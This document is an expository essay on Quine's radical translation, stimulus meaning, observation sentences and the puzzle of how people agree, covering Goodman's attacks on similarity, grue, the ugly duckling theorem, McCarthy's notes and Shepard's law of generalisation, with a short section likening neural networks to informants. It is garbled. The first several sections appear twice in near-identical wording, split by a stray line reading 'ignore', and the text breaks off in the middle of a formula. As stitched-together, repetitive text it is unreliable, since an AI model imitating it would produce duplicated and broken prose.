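# Shared innate similarity standards and agreement in translation

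## Radical translation and the puzzle of agreement

People agree about simple observations. When rain falls, every English speaker present will assent to "It's raining", and a traveller who picks up a foreign language without an interpreter soon finds out which of its sentences go with rain. According to the thesis of shared innate similarity standards, people agree because natural selection has given them matching standards of what resembles what, so they sort the scenes in front of them alike. The American philosopher and logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) arrived at this thesis in the 1990s, as the answer to a difficulty that had bothered him in his account of translation since the 1960s.

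According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, naturalism was fundamental to Quine's whole outlook. He thought that philosophy has no standpoint outside science, so an account of how people come to know the world must itself be part of science. Science finds that people learn about the world only through impacts on their sensory receptors. He also thought the word "meaning", which other philosophers used to explain things, was too unclear to explain anything. So he asked what evidence a translator has, and used the answer to judge how much sense talk of meaning makes.

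In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) used the term radical translation for translating a wholly unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour in observable circumstances. Real translators nearly always have more to go on. Frisian and English have related word forms, Hungarian and English have many long-established translations, and even for a remote language somebody can usually find a chain of people who each partly understand the next person's language. Quine excluded these aids to see how much the behavioural evidence alone would support.

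The linguist's evidence is what people say and what is happening around them. Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, admitted that this is meagre, but pointed out that native speakers never had anything better, since every child learns a language by observing how others talk and being corrected by them. Critics complained that his conclusions about translation follow from his behaviourism. He agreed, but replied that linguists, unlike psychologists, have no choice about being behaviourists.

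### How the linguist begins

A rabbit scurries by, and the linguist's informant says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation, meaning it as a whole sentence, something like "Lo, a rabbit".

Listening alone will not improve this guess very much. Suppose, with Quine, that the language has three short sentences that match "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The informant volunteers one remark at a time, so a linguist who only listens will record separate occasions for each sentence and never learn that the man who said "Rabbit" would just as readily have agreed to "Animal". She has to say "Gavagai?" herself, in one situation after another, and note whether he assents, dissents or does neither.

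The linguist must be able to tell a yes from a no. Gestures are a poor guide, since Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of English ones. Suppose her informant has answered her questions with "Evet" and "Yok", and she doesn't know which is which. She can repeat his own remarks back to him. People mostly assent to what they have just said, so if he keeps answering "Evet", it probably means "yes". She can also answer his remarks with each of the two words and see which has the calmer effect. Neither test is conclusive, and if all her later work goes badly, she may switch to the opposite guess.

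The linguist faces a further difficulty, because a man can say yes in the presence of a rabbit without saying yes because of it. A man asked whether somebody is away tracking a giraffe may say yes all day, whatever crosses his path. A change of verdict settles the matter. If the linguist asks "Gavagai?" and gets a no, then asks again after a rabbit appears and gets a yes, the rabbit's appearance prompted the yes.

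Quine turned this test into a definition. A stimulation σ belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence S, for a given speaker, if and only if there is some stimulation σ′ such that, if the speaker underwent σ′, heard the question S, underwent σ and heard S again, he would dissent the first time and assent the second. The *negative* stimulus meaning is defined in the same way, with "assent" and "dissent" exchanged, and the stimulus meaning of S is the pair. For "Rabbit", the affirmative half includes the many ways a rabbit in plain view can strike the senses, and the negative half includes, for instance, the look of an empty lawn. Because the definition concerns what the speaker would do, stimulus meaning is a disposition, like solubility in water, and it covers stimulations that he never undergoes.

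The definition deliberately refers to stimulations and not to rabbits. A speaker will say yes to a good dummy rabbit and may not say yes to a real one in bad light, so "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have to match in what reaches the speaker's senses. In 1960 Quine identified a visual stimulation with the changing pattern of light that falls on the eye. By 1992 he had moved it just inside the body, defining a stimulation as the set of all the outward-facing sensory receptors that fire on an occasion, in the order they fire. The puzzle arises from this change.

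### Observation sentences

The method works well for only some sentences. When someone looking at a friend's face is asked "Bachelor?", his answer depends on what he knows about that friend. Since no two people have the same friends, the stimulus meaning of "Bachelor" varies widely among English speakers, though they all use the word correctly. The stimulus meaning of "Red" varies very little, and that of "Rabbit" only slightly more. Quine imagines, for example, a local fly that is found near rabbits. Natives who notice the fly above a blur in the grass will say yes to "Gavagai?", but a linguist who has never heard of the fly would say no to "Rabbit?". Because of such differences, she can only match stimulus meanings approximately.

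Quine calls a sentence an *observation sentence* if speakers of the language can agree on it outright when they witness the occasion. His examples are "It's raining", "It's getting cold" and "That's a rabbit". "Men are mortal" does not qualify, because speakers' verdict on it stays the same from one occasion to the next. The agreement must also be public. An angler's "I just felt a nibble" depends on what he feels at that moment, so it is an observation sentence for each angler individually. It is not one for the group, because the people beside him did not feel the nibble and so cannot agree outright that it happened.

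Observation sentences matter to Quine for more than translation. Children enter language through them, and scientists check their theories against them. However abstract a chemist's hypothesis is, somebody eventually has to heat the mineral, read a thermometer and smell hydrogen sulfide, and the others in the room have to agree. If nobody can explain what that agreement consists of, the account of scientific evidence also has a gap.

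### From sentences to a manual

Observation sentences make up only a small part of a language, since most of what people say has little to do with what an onlooker can see at the time. The linguist can still get a little further with the same kind of evidence. If some sentences look like compounds of others, she can compare the situations in which her informant assents to the compound with those in which he assents to the parts, and so form a plausible hypothesis about the local words for "and", "or" and "not".

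After that she has to guess more boldly. She cuts the sentences she cannot yet explain into recurring pieces. Some of these pieces also appear in observation sentences she has already translated, and she pairs them with English words accordingly. Quine calls such conjectured pairings *analytical hypotheses*. She uses them to guess at a few of the unexplained sentences, then uses those guesses to interpret others. She builds up vocabulary and grammar together until her rules give an English counterpart for every sentence the language allows, including sentences nobody has yet uttered. Such a scheme is a *translation manual*. Hers would pair "gavagai" with "rabbit", include an entry for whatever she has taken to be the plural, and give rules for combining them.

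The linguist expects successive remarks to have some bearing on each other. She avoids translations that have her informant asserting glaring falsehoods, unless avoiding them would require a grammar too complicated for children to have learned. Mostly she relies on imagining herself in his place. A translation manual is successful when conversation runs smoothly and negotiations succeed. A bewildered look is a sign that something has gone wrong, perhaps much earlier.

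Quine saw little reason to expect that another linguist who started afresh would end up with the same manual. His thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation* is that two manuals can each fit all the behaviour of a people and yet conflict, so that one prescribes translations which the maker of the other would reject. He added that neither linguist would then have missed anything, because there is no further fact about what the sentences mean. He credits Massey with an artificial example of such a conflict. One manual takes people's sentences at face value. The other swaps affirmation with negation, "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", and treats anybody who volunteers a sentence as denying it. Where one linguist hears a man affirm that it is raining, the other hears him deny that it isn't. Quine found this construction weak, since nothing supports treating volunteered remarks as denials,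 and he put more trust in an example by Levy that uses deviant geometries. He did not expect a real-life case, because nobody is going to carry out a radical translation of the same language twice.

The indeterminacy thesis is controversial, but it has little effect on "Gavagai" taken as a whole sentence. Quine says the sentence is firmly translatable as "Lo, a rabbit", and that rival manuals agree best on observation sentences in general. He found it hard to explain why they agree.

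### The puzzle

On the account so far, "Rabbit" translates "Gavagai" because the two sentences have the same, or nearly the same, stimulus meaning, which is to say that the same stimulations prompt assent to both. But a stimulation is now a firing of certain receptors, and the linguist and the informant each have their own. Quine asks how they can share a stimulation if they share no receptors.

Requiring similar rather than identical stimulations does not solve the problem, because it would mean matching each of the translator's nerve endings with a counterpart in the informant. In *Observation Sentences Revisited*, which traces the difficulty through Quine's writings, Kemp (2022) explains that no two people have nerves laid out in exactly the same way, and that there is no reason to expect even a rough correspondence between their receptors. Even if there were one, it should not matter,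 since translators have never had to examine informants' receptors to reach agreement with them.

*Word and Object* had already given examples of people who reach agreement in different ways. People looking at a square tile from different positions each receive a different, lopsided four-sided image on the retina, yet they all call the tile "square". A man who cannot tell red from green learns to use the word "red" nearly as well as his neighbours by attending to brightness, shape and setting, so he applies it to blossoms but not to leaves, and to lobsters only after they are boiled. Quine compared speakers of one language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, each with a different arrangement of twigs inside.

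Among speakers of one language, this agreement is easy to explain. Society rewards a child for saying "red" in front of red things and discourages the word elsewhere, whatever goes on in the child's nerves. I think this explains much of the colour-blind man's agreement with other speakers.

ignore

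## Radical translation and the puzzle of agreement

People agree about simple observations. When it rains, every English speaker present will assent to "It's raining", and a traveller who picks up a foreign language without an interpreter soon finds out which of its sentences go with rain. According to the thesis of shared innate similarity standards, people agree because natural selection has given them matching standards of what resembles what, so they sort the scenes in front of them alike. The American philosopher and logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) arrived at this explanation in the 1990s to resolve a difficulty in his own account of translation that had bothered him since the 1960s.

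According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, naturalism was fundamental to Quine's whole outlook. He thought that philosophy has no standpoint outside science, so an account of how people come to know the world must itself be part of science. He also held that, according to science, people learn about the world only through impacts on their sensory receptors. He thought that "meaning", which other philosophers used to explain things, was too unclear to explain anything. So he asked what evidence a translator has, and used the answer to judge how much sense talk of meaning makes.

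In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) gave the name radical translation to working out a wholly unknown language from its speakers' behaviour in observable circumstances. Translators nearly always have more to go on. Frisian and English have related word forms, Hungarian and English have many traditional translation equivalents, and even for a remote language, it is usually possible to recruit a chain of people who partly understand their neighbours. Quine set these aids aside to see how much the behavioural evidence alone would support.

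The translator's evidence is what people say and what is happening around them at the time. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) admitted that this is meagre, but pointed out that native speakers never had anything better, since every child learns a language by observing how others talk and being corrected by them. Critics complained that his conclusions about translation follow from his behaviourism. Quine agreed, but replied that linguists, unlike psychologists, have no choice but to be behaviourists.

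### How the linguist begins

A rabbit scurries by, and the linguist's informant says "Gavagai". The linguist tentatively translates this as "Rabbit", meant as a whole sentence, something like "Lo, a rabbit".

Listening alone will not improve this guess very much. Suppose, as Quine does, that the language has three short sentences which in fact match "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The informant volunteers one remark at a time, so a linguist who only listens will record a separate set of occasions for each sentence, and will never learn that the man who said "Rabbit" would just as readily have agreed to "Animal". She has to say "Gavagai?" herself, in one situation after another, and note whether he assents, dissents or does neither.

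To do this, the linguist must be able to tell a yes from a no. Gestures are a poor guide (Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of English ones). Suppose the informant has answered her queries with "Evet" and "Yok", and she doesn't know which is which. She can repeat his remarks back to him. People mostly assent to what they have just said, so if he keeps answering "Evet", it probably means "yes". She can also answer his remarks with each of the two words and see which he takes more calmly. Neither test is conclusive, and if all her later work goes badly, she may discard the guess and start again.

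A speaker may also say yes when a rabbit is present without the rabbit having prompted the answer. If asked whether somebody is away tracking a giraffe, for example, he may say yes all day, whatever crosses his path. The linguist can tell that the rabbit prompted a yes if the answer changes when the rabbit appears. She asks "Gavagai?" and gets a no, then asks again after a rabbit appears and gets a yes.

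Quine turned this test into a definition. A stimulation σ belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence S, for a given speaker, if and only if there is some stimulation σ′ such that, if the speaker were to undergo σ′, hear the question S, undergo σ and hear S again, he would dissent the first time and assent the second. The *negative stimulus meaning* is defined in the same way, with "assent" and "dissent" exchanged, and the stimulus meaning of S is the pair of the two. For "Rabbit", the affirmative half includes the many ways in which a rabbit in plain view can strike the senses, and the negative half includes, for instance, the look of an empty lawn. Because the definition concerns what the speaker would do, stimulus meaning is a disposition, like solubility, and it covers stimulations that he never undergoes.

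The definition is deliberately stated in terms of stimulations, not rabbits. A good dummy rabbit will prompt a speaker to say yes, and a real one in bad light may not, so "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have to be matched by what reaches the speaker's senses. In 1960 Quine identified a visual stimulation with the changing pattern of light that falls on the eye. By 1992 he had redefined a stimulation as the set of all the outward-facing sensory receptors that fire on an occasion, taken in the order they fire. The whole puzzle arises from this change.

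### Observation sentences

The method works well for only some sentences. When someone looking at a friend's face is asked "Bachelor?", his answer depends on what he knows about that friend. People have different friends, so the stimulus meaning of "Bachelor" varies greatly among English speakers, though they all use the word correctly. The stimulus meaning of "Red" varies little, and that of "Rabbit" somewhat more. Quine imagines a local fly that is often found near rabbits. Natives who notice the fly near a blur in the grass will say yes to "Gavagai?", but a linguist who has never heard of the fly would not say yes to "Rabbit?". So she never gets an exact match of stimulus meanings and settles for a close one.

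Quine calls a sentence an *observation sentence* if speakers of the language can agree on it outright when they witness the occasion. His examples are "It's raining", "It's getting cold" and "That's a rabbit". "Men are mortal" does not qualify, because its truth does not vary from one occasion to the next. The agreement must also be public. Any angler's "I just felt a nibble" depends firmly on what he feels at that moment, but the people beside him don't feel it and so cannot agree outright. It is therefore an observation sentence for each angler individually but not for the group.

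For Quine, these sentences matter beyond translation, because children enter language through them and scientists use them to check their theories. A chemist's hypothesis may be very abstract, but to test it somebody eventually has to heat the mineral, read a thermometer and smell hydrogen sulfide, and the others in the room have to agree. If nobody can explain what their agreement consists in, the account of scientific evidence has a gap too.

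### From sentences to a manual

Most of what people say has little to do with what an onlooker can see at the time, so the linguist soon runs out of observation sentences to translate. She can still get a little further on the same kind of evidence. If some sentences look like compounds of others, she can compare the situations in which her informant assents to the compound with those in which he assents to the parts, and so make a plausible guess at the local words for "and", "or" and "not".

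She then has to guess more boldly, cutting the sentences she cannot yet explain into recurring pieces. Some of these pieces also occur in observation sentences she has already translated, and she uses those translations to pair the pieces with English words. Quine calls such conjectured pairings *analytical hypotheses*. She uses them to guess at a few of the unexplained sentences, then uses those guesses to guess at others. She builds up vocabulary and grammar together until her rules give an English counterpart for every sentence the language allows, including sentences nobody has yet uttered. Such a scheme is a *translation manual*. Hers would contain an entry pairing "gavagai" with "rabbit", another for whatever she has taken to be the plural, and rules for combining them.

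The linguist expects successive remarks to have some bearing on each other. She avoids translations that have her informant asserting glaring falsehoods, but she accepts them if the alternative is an extremely complicated grammar, because children had to be able to learn the language. Mostly she imagines herself in his place. Her manual is successful if conversation runs smoothly and negotiations succeed. A bewildered look is a sign that something has gone wrong, perhaps much earlier.

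Quine saw little reason to expect that another linguist who started afresh would produce an equivalent manual. His thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation* is that two manuals can each fit all the behaviour of a people and yet conflict, so that one prescribes translations which the maker of the other would reject. He added that neither linguist has then missed anything, because there is no further fact about what the sentences mean. In an artificial example that he credits to Massey, one manual takes people's sentences at face value. The rival manual swaps affirmation with negation, "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", and treats anybody who volunteers a sentence as denying it. If the first linguist takes a man to affirm that it is raining, the second takes him to deny that it isn't. Quine found this construction weak, since nothing supports treating volunteered remarks as denials,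 and he put more trust in an example by Levy that uses deviant geometries. He did not expect a real-life case, because nobody will carry out a radical translation of the same language twice.

Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate is controversial, but it largely does not apply to "Gavagai" taken as a whole sentence, which he says is firmly translatable as "Lo, a rabbit". He says rival translation manuals agree best on observation sentences in general, but he found it hard to explain why they agree.

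### The puzzle

On the account so far, "Rabbit" translates "Gavagai" because the two sentences have the same, or nearly the same, stimulus meaning, which is to say that the same stimulations prompt assent to both. But a stimulation is now the firing of certain receptors, and the linguist and the informant have no receptors in common. Quine asks how they can then share a stimulation.

Kemp (2022), in *Observation Sentences Revisited*, traces the difficulty through Quine's writings and explains why requiring similar stimulations instead of identical ones does not resolve it. Similarity would require matching each of the linguist's nerve endings with a counterpart in the informant. But no two people have nerves laid out in exactly the same way, and there is no reason to expect even a rough correspondence between their receptors. Even if there were one, it ought not to matter, since a translator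 can agree with an informant about a rabbit without examining his retina.

*Word and Object* had already described cases of people who reach agreement in different ways. People looking at a square tile from different positions each receive a differently skewed four-sided image on the retina, yet all call the tile "square". A man who cannot tell red from green learns to use the word "red" nearly as well as his neighbours by attending to brightness, shape and setting, so he applies it to blossoms and boiled lobsters but not to leaves or live lobsters. Quine compared speakers of one language to bushes clipped into identical elephants, with the twigs inside arranged differently in each.

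Social training offers a ready explanation for this agreement among speakers of one language. Society rewards a child for saying "red" in front of red things and discourages the word elsewhere, whatever happens in the child's nerves. This surely explains much of the colour-blind man's case. But different societies trained the linguist and her informant, and she arrived at "Rabbit" after one or two rabbits, with hardly any training from him.

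In a 1996 essay, which Kemp quotes, Quine finally stated the problem in a form that shows this. A rabbit appears, the native says "Gavagai", and the translator conjectures "Rabbit". When they later see another rabbit, the translator says "Gavagai" and the native concurs. Each judges the two occasions alike by their own standards of similarity, and nothing so far requires those standards to coincide. The native might have grouped the first rabbit with other things that move at dusk, or that turn up on that path, and then he would not have concurred. But he does concur, and a second linguist, with a different nervous system, would have made the same guess and had the same success. Matching anatomy might have helped to explain this agreement, but that explanation is not available, so Quine asked, "What then does?"

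Quine tried for some three decades to redefine the problem of agreement away or to do without an answer. Then, in a reply to the philosopher Gary Ebbs, he attributed the agreement to a "preestablished" harmony of similarity standards rooted in natural selection.

### When one party is a machine

Quine extended the question beyond human beings. The philosopher Dutra, in *Princípios, seu papel na filosofia e nas ciências*, quotes an early discussion in which Quine ridicules the "myth" of matching nerve endings by asking what will happen on Mars. Martians will have no nerve endings that correspond to ours, but Quine did not think this made it hopeless to relate their language to ours. In *Pursuit of Truth* he also compared human speakers to "dissimilar machines similarly programmed". An artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical settings, is certainly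 dissimilar to us, but whether it is similarly programmed is an open question.

Stating the question exactly requires four terms from the study of such systems. An *inductive bias* is what makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples equally well. A learner shown three red balls under a single label might go on to apply the label to green balls or to red kerchiefs. Both generalisations fit the examples, so the choice depends on the learner's inductive bias. A *representation* is the list of numbers a trained network uses to encode an input, such as a photograph. The network treats photographs as more alike when their lists are closer together. A *world model* is the set of terms and regularities an agent uses to describe and predict its environment. The linguist's world model includes rabbits, grass and rain, and how they behave. A *bridge* is a mapping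 from the terms of one world model to those of another. The dictionary entry that pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit" is a very small bridge.

An engineer can train a network on photographs that people have labelled until it answers "rabbit" to pictures of rabbits. She can then question it as the linguist questioned her informant, by presenting a scene, asking "Rabbit?" and recording a yes or no. Stimulus meaning extends fairly easily to the network, with pixel values in place of sensory receptors. The puzzle of agreement returns too, because those pixels don't correspond to human nerve endings, yet the network agrees with people about the next rabbit.

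The puzzle is harder when one of the parties is a neural network. When two people agree, their common ancestry may explain why, but a network has no ancestors. Its inductive bias comes from its design and training, and the examples people chose for it are compatible with many ways of generalizing. A translation that pairs the network's term with "rabbit" may therefore hold for every picture tried so far and still fail on the next one, where the informant would have said "Gavagai".

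## What a standard of similarity is

Whether an informant or a network responds yes to the next rabbit depends on how much the new scene resembles, for that informant or network, the earlier scenes in which yes was the right answer. Quine needed a definition of this resemblance that an observer could test, even though it sounds like a private feeling. He also needed to define it for one individual at a time, since comparing one person's nerves with another's had failed.

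### Same receptors and same response

In *From Stimulus to Science*, Quine (1995) distinguished two relations, both called "similarity". Both hold between global stimuli, the ordered sets of firing receptors that he had earlier called stimulations.

Two global stimuli are *receptually similar* to the extent that they contain the same receptors in the same order. A physiologist with good enough instruments could measure this without watching how the individual behaves.

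*Perceptual similarity* shows only in behaviour, and Quine's test for it uses rewards and penalties. Imagine a dog that sometimes lifts a paw. A trainer feeds it for lifting the paw in the presence of scene A and scolds it for doing the same in the presence of scene B, until it reliably lifts the paw at A and keeps still at B. Then she shows it a new scene, C. If the dog lifts its paw, C is more similar to A than to B by the dog's standard. If it keeps still, C is closer to B. (A single trial proves little, because the dog may keep still out of tiredness or fright.)

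The trainer cannot really show the dog A twice, because no scene triggers exactly the same receptors on two occasions. Hylton and Kemp (2023), in *Notes to Willard Van Orman Quine*, define perceptual similarity in a way that allows for this. In the dog example, C is perceptually more similar to A than to B if C evokes a response that the individual learned from stimulations receptually similar to A, and does not evoke one learned from stimulations receptually similar to B. Receptual similarity is therefore needed only to determine what counts as a repetition of the lesson. It compares the same animal's receptors at different times, so it avoids the problem of matching nerves between individuals.

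The definition always involves three stimulations. It can determine whether C is closer to A than to B, but it gives no meaning to the question of whether C and A are similar without comparison to a third stimulation.

Receptual and perceptual similarity often do not match. A rectangle triggers quite different receptors when seen from the front and then from one side, but people still respond to the two views alike. Quine attributed this to an inborn tendency to associate different perspectives. Conversely, an empty lawn and the same lawn with a rabbit at the far end trigger nearly the same receptors, but an informant will say no to "Gavagai?" at the first and yes at the second.

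A global stimulus contains far more than anybody responds to. When the rabbit runs by, the informant's receptors also register the grass, the breeze and the ground under his feet. Quine called the part that matters *salient* and defined it in terms of perceptual similarity. The salient receptors in a global stimulus are the ones it shares with other global stimuli that the individual treats as similar to it. Salience also makes it possible to teach a word by pointing, because the learner has to pick out the right part of the scene. The definition seems weakest where similar views share few receptors, for example when one rabbit appears on the left and the next on the right.

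### Why some standard must come first

In *Word and Object*, Quine described how a baby might learn its first word. It babbles something like "Mama" while its mother's face happens to be near, and her delight rewards it. If a sudden breeze was blowing at the same moment, the baby may also tend to say "Mama" at the next breeze, but nobody rewards it for that and the tendency dies out. The baby keeps being rewarded for saying "Mama" when it sees its mother's face, although it sees the face from a new angle each time.

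All this works only if the baby already treats one view of the face as more like another view of the face than like a breeze. If it found every stimulation equally similar to every other, a dozen rewards for saying "Red" in front of red things would make it no more likely to say "Red" in front of a thirteenth red thing than in front of a blue one. The child must therefore "sense more resemblance between some stimulations than between others" before any training starts.

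Experience can change this standard later, but it cannot supply the first one, because a child already needs a standard to apply what it learns from one example to the next. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes a later passage in which Quine made the point in terms of behavioural psychology. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without a prior spacing of qualities, "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different", and the animal could never form a habit. Quine did not think this prior spacing threatened empiricism, because the strictest empiricist psychologists took it for granted.

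The argument is hard to resist, but its conclusion is only that anything that learns from examples must start with *some* unequal spacing. It doesn't establish which spacing, or whether any two learners start with the same one. Quine needed a separate argument, from natural selection, for the match between people's spacings.

An observer can work out how similar things seem to a child from how the child learns. Quine imagined rewarding a child for saying "Red" at crimson and discouraging it at yellow. If the child then says "Red" at pink but not at orange, the crimson is nearer to the pink than to the orange in what he called the child's quality space, an early name for a similarity space. The child's hesitations give further clues. The observer can also infer differences too small for the child to notice. If the child can tell A from C but cannot tell B from either, B must differ slightly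 from both.

Quine credited the philosopher Donald Davidson with noticing a flaw in this mapping. The tests also teach the child, so they may create the spacing they seem to reveal. Quine thought one could dismiss this worry if children who took the tests in different orders turned out to have much the same space. But he noticed that this check can only confirm spaces that are uniform from child to child. It could not distinguish a child whose inborn spacing was unusual from one whose spacing the tests had altered. So anyone who wants to show that people share their standards should avoid a method that can only detect shared ones.

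A single space is also not enough. No chain of small steps leads from sounds to colours, so each sense needs its own space. Even within sight, the child's behaviour may not yield a single set of distances. A red ball seems closer to a green ball than to a red kerchief while the child is learning "Ball", but closer to the kerchief while it is learning "Red". Quine concluded that one distance may have to give way to several, each in a different "respect", but did not pursue the matter further.

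### Goodman's attack

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity", published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) argued that similarity seems to solve philosophical problems but itself has to be explained. Any two things are similar in some way, so a speaker who calls them similar has said nothing until she adds in what way. Once she adds it, she no longer needs the word "similar". To say that two balls are similar in being red is just to say that they are both red.

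Which things count as more similar also depends on which properties matter to the person comparing them. In Goodman's airport example, a bystander may sort suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about their destination and owner. Goodman also describes three glasses, the first two filled with colourless liquid and the third with bright red liquid. The first two look more alike, but the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with vegetable dye, so to a thirsty person the first and third are more similar. The same problem arises even with musical notes, which seem to lie in a single line from low to high. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave up, but few musicians would say that it resembles the D more.

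Quine's notion of perceptual similarity withstands some of this criticism. A similarity standard belongs to a particular individual, so the definition already specifies who is comparing. It is also a disposition that a child has before it can speak, so the objection that the word "similar" is redundant does not apply to it. But the example of the thirsty person shows that a standard also depends on time and purpose, since the same man may group the glasses differently once he is thirsty. So the linguist and her informant can have matching standards only if they are looking at the rabbit with roughly the same interests.

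Goodman also raised a harder problem. He suggested that people's inductive practice, the way they project from past cases to new ones, may determine what counts as similar, whereas philosophers had hoped that similarity would guide the practice. Quine seems to agree, since his test infers similarity from how an animal generalises. But if being similar to A just consists in making the dog lift its paw, then C's similarity to A cannot explain why the dog lifted its paw at C.

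One answer is that a spacing measured with one response should predict other responses. If the dog groups C with A when the trainer teaches it to lift a paw, it should do so again when she teaches it to bark. These predictions can be wrong, so the explanation has content to the extent that they succeed. The ball and the kerchief show that they sometimes fail.

### Why counting properties does not help

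Goodman argued that we cannot avoid these choices by counting the properties two things share and treating the total as a measure of similarity that holds for every observer. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved essentially the same result in the 1960s. It is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that an ugly duckling has as many properties in common with a swan as two swans have with each other.

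In this proof, a property is the class of things that have it. Among n objects there are 2ⁿ classes, because each object is either in or out. If a class contains two particular objects, each of the other n − 2 can still be in or out, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such classes. This number depends only on n, so it is the same for every pair.

Take four objects: a red ball, a green ball, a red kerchief and a green kerchief. They form 16 classes. The red ball and the green ball occur together in four of these, namely the two balls alone, the two balls with the red kerchief, the two balls with the green kerchief, and all four objects. The red ball and the green kerchief have neither shape nor colour in common, but they too occur together in four classes: the pair alone, the pair with the green ball, the pair with the red kerchief, and all four objects. (Goodman omits the empty class and so gets 15 in all.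 The four stay the same.)

Most people would object that "red ball or green kerchief" is not a real property, while "ball" is. Accepting this objection means giving up on simply counting shared classes, because some classes now matter more than others. Suppose a learner gives the class of balls a weight of 4, the class of red things a weight of 1, and every other class that contains the red ball a weight of 0. The red ball then scores 4 with the green ball, 1 with the red kerchief and 0 with the green kerchief, and these differences come entirely from the weights.

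Goodman considered several ways to avoid the result that every two things have equally many properties in common. Counting properties of properties changes the number, but it is still the same for every pair. In an infinite universe, every pair has infinitely many properties in common, so the pairs are again equal. One could also distinguish between properties that belong to exactly the same things, but he thought nobody knew how to tell such properties apart, let alone count them. He accepted that weighting properties would produce differences, but objected that the weights vary with context and interest and so cannot give similarity a firm foundation.

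The ugly duckling theorem mostly supports Quine. A learner who weighted all classes equally would find a thirteenth red thing no more like the first twelve than a blue thing is. The theorem also shows that the learner would not gain a preference for some classes over others merely because the world contained more properties.

### Grue, and what Quine replied

Goodman's best-known puzzle raises the same difficulty for prediction. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before some future date, say the end of this century, and it is green, or if no one examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. But emeralds first dug up in the next century will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

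The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this does not show that "grue" is an odder word than "green". Goodman made this point by introducing a partner, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions a date.

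Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, discussed grue together with a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven seems to support the law that all ravens are black. That law is logically equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens", which a green leaf fits, so a green leaf should also support the law about ravens. Quine traced both puzzles to people's "innate flair" for natural kinds, meaning groups such as ravens or emeralds whose members seem to belong together.

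Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about further ones. Quine proposed that projectible predicates are those that pick out kinds, and that the complement of a kind need not be a kind. Ravens form a kind, but non-ravens, which include leaves, shoes and planets, do not. Green things form a kind and grue things do not, because by human standards two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green emerald resembles a blue one.

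According to *Natural kinds* (2016), a course handout on Quine's essay, Quine tried to define similarity through kinds and kinds through similarity, and neither attempt worked. Defining things as similar if they belong to one kind doesn't explain how they can be *more* or *less* similar. Defining kinds through similarity is also difficult, because red things may form a kind but resemble and differ from each other in all sorts of ways besides colour.

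The logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap had tried more carefully to define qualities by resemblance. On his account, a quality corresponds roughly to a largest possible class of items that all resemble one another. Goodman used three discs to show how this can fail. One is half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two of the discs share a colour, but no colour is shared by all three.

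Quine conceded that nobody can define similarity in logical terms, but held that people cannot learn anything without it. Their shared sense of similarity explains why everybody expects the next emerald to be green. It does not show that they are right to expect this, so Quine appealed again to natural selection to justify the expectation.

He also thought that people partly outgrow the standard they are born with. The blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he says that a person's sense of similarity changes, and even multiplies, as the person matures. Scientists eventually adopt standards that depend on their theories, and count things as similar to the degree that they could replace each other in the workings of the universe. Colour loses the most importance in this change. The article *Simple Colours* (2009) opens with his remark that colour "is king in our innate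 quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". The innate standard still matters for translation, because a linguist and an informant who share no theories can only begin with things they can both observe, such as rabbits and rain.

### McCarthy's way round the problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, began *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) by remarking that some philosophical problems have to be solved before AI can succeed, while others have to be evaded. He put the problem discussed in *Natural Kinds* in the second group.

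McCarthy pointed out that Hempel's puzzle never bothers a baby. A baby is ready to treat a black raven as evidence that ravens are black, but it lacks the language to formulate "All non-black things are non-ravens", let alone to see that this is equivalent to "All ravens are black". He suggested building a robot the same way. It would state its hypotheses in a restricted language, L1, in which a sentence need not have a logically equivalent reversed form. It could reason about those sentences in a richer language, L2, which would contain full logic. He left open exactly what L1 should contain.

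This deals with the ravens but does not seem to deal with grue. "All emeralds are grue" has the same simple form as "All emeralds are green", so a robot with "grue" among its basic words could easily state it in L1. The designer also has to choose the words, and by doing so she gives the robot a similarity standard of her own making.

McCarthy also disagreed with Quine about what is innate. Quine thought that certain similarities are built in and that a child has to learn to tell one apple from another. McCarthy thought that some of the kinds might be built in too, and that children probably pick out individual objects long before they speak. He wrote that on Quine's account "yellow" should be easier to learn than "apple", but the reverse is true. Children learn colour words late, even when their parents try hard to teach them, which suggested to him that colour does not dominate even for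 young children. His evidence in the notes is brief and informal, and it does not settle the matter, since he also mentioned research suggesting that people are born with the divisions between colours and only have to learn the names.

### Distance and generalisation

Quine's test gives an order: C is closer to A than to B. The American psychologist Roger Shepard found a way to turn such orders into numbers. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), he collected experiments on how readily people and pigeons extend a response from one stimulus, such as a particular hue, to others. He assumed only that the response weakens as the distance between stimuli grows. A computer then placed the stimuli as points in a space with few dimensions, so that the order of the distances matched the order of the responses. When Shepard plotted response against distance,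 the points lay close to an exponential curve:

g = e⁻ᵈ

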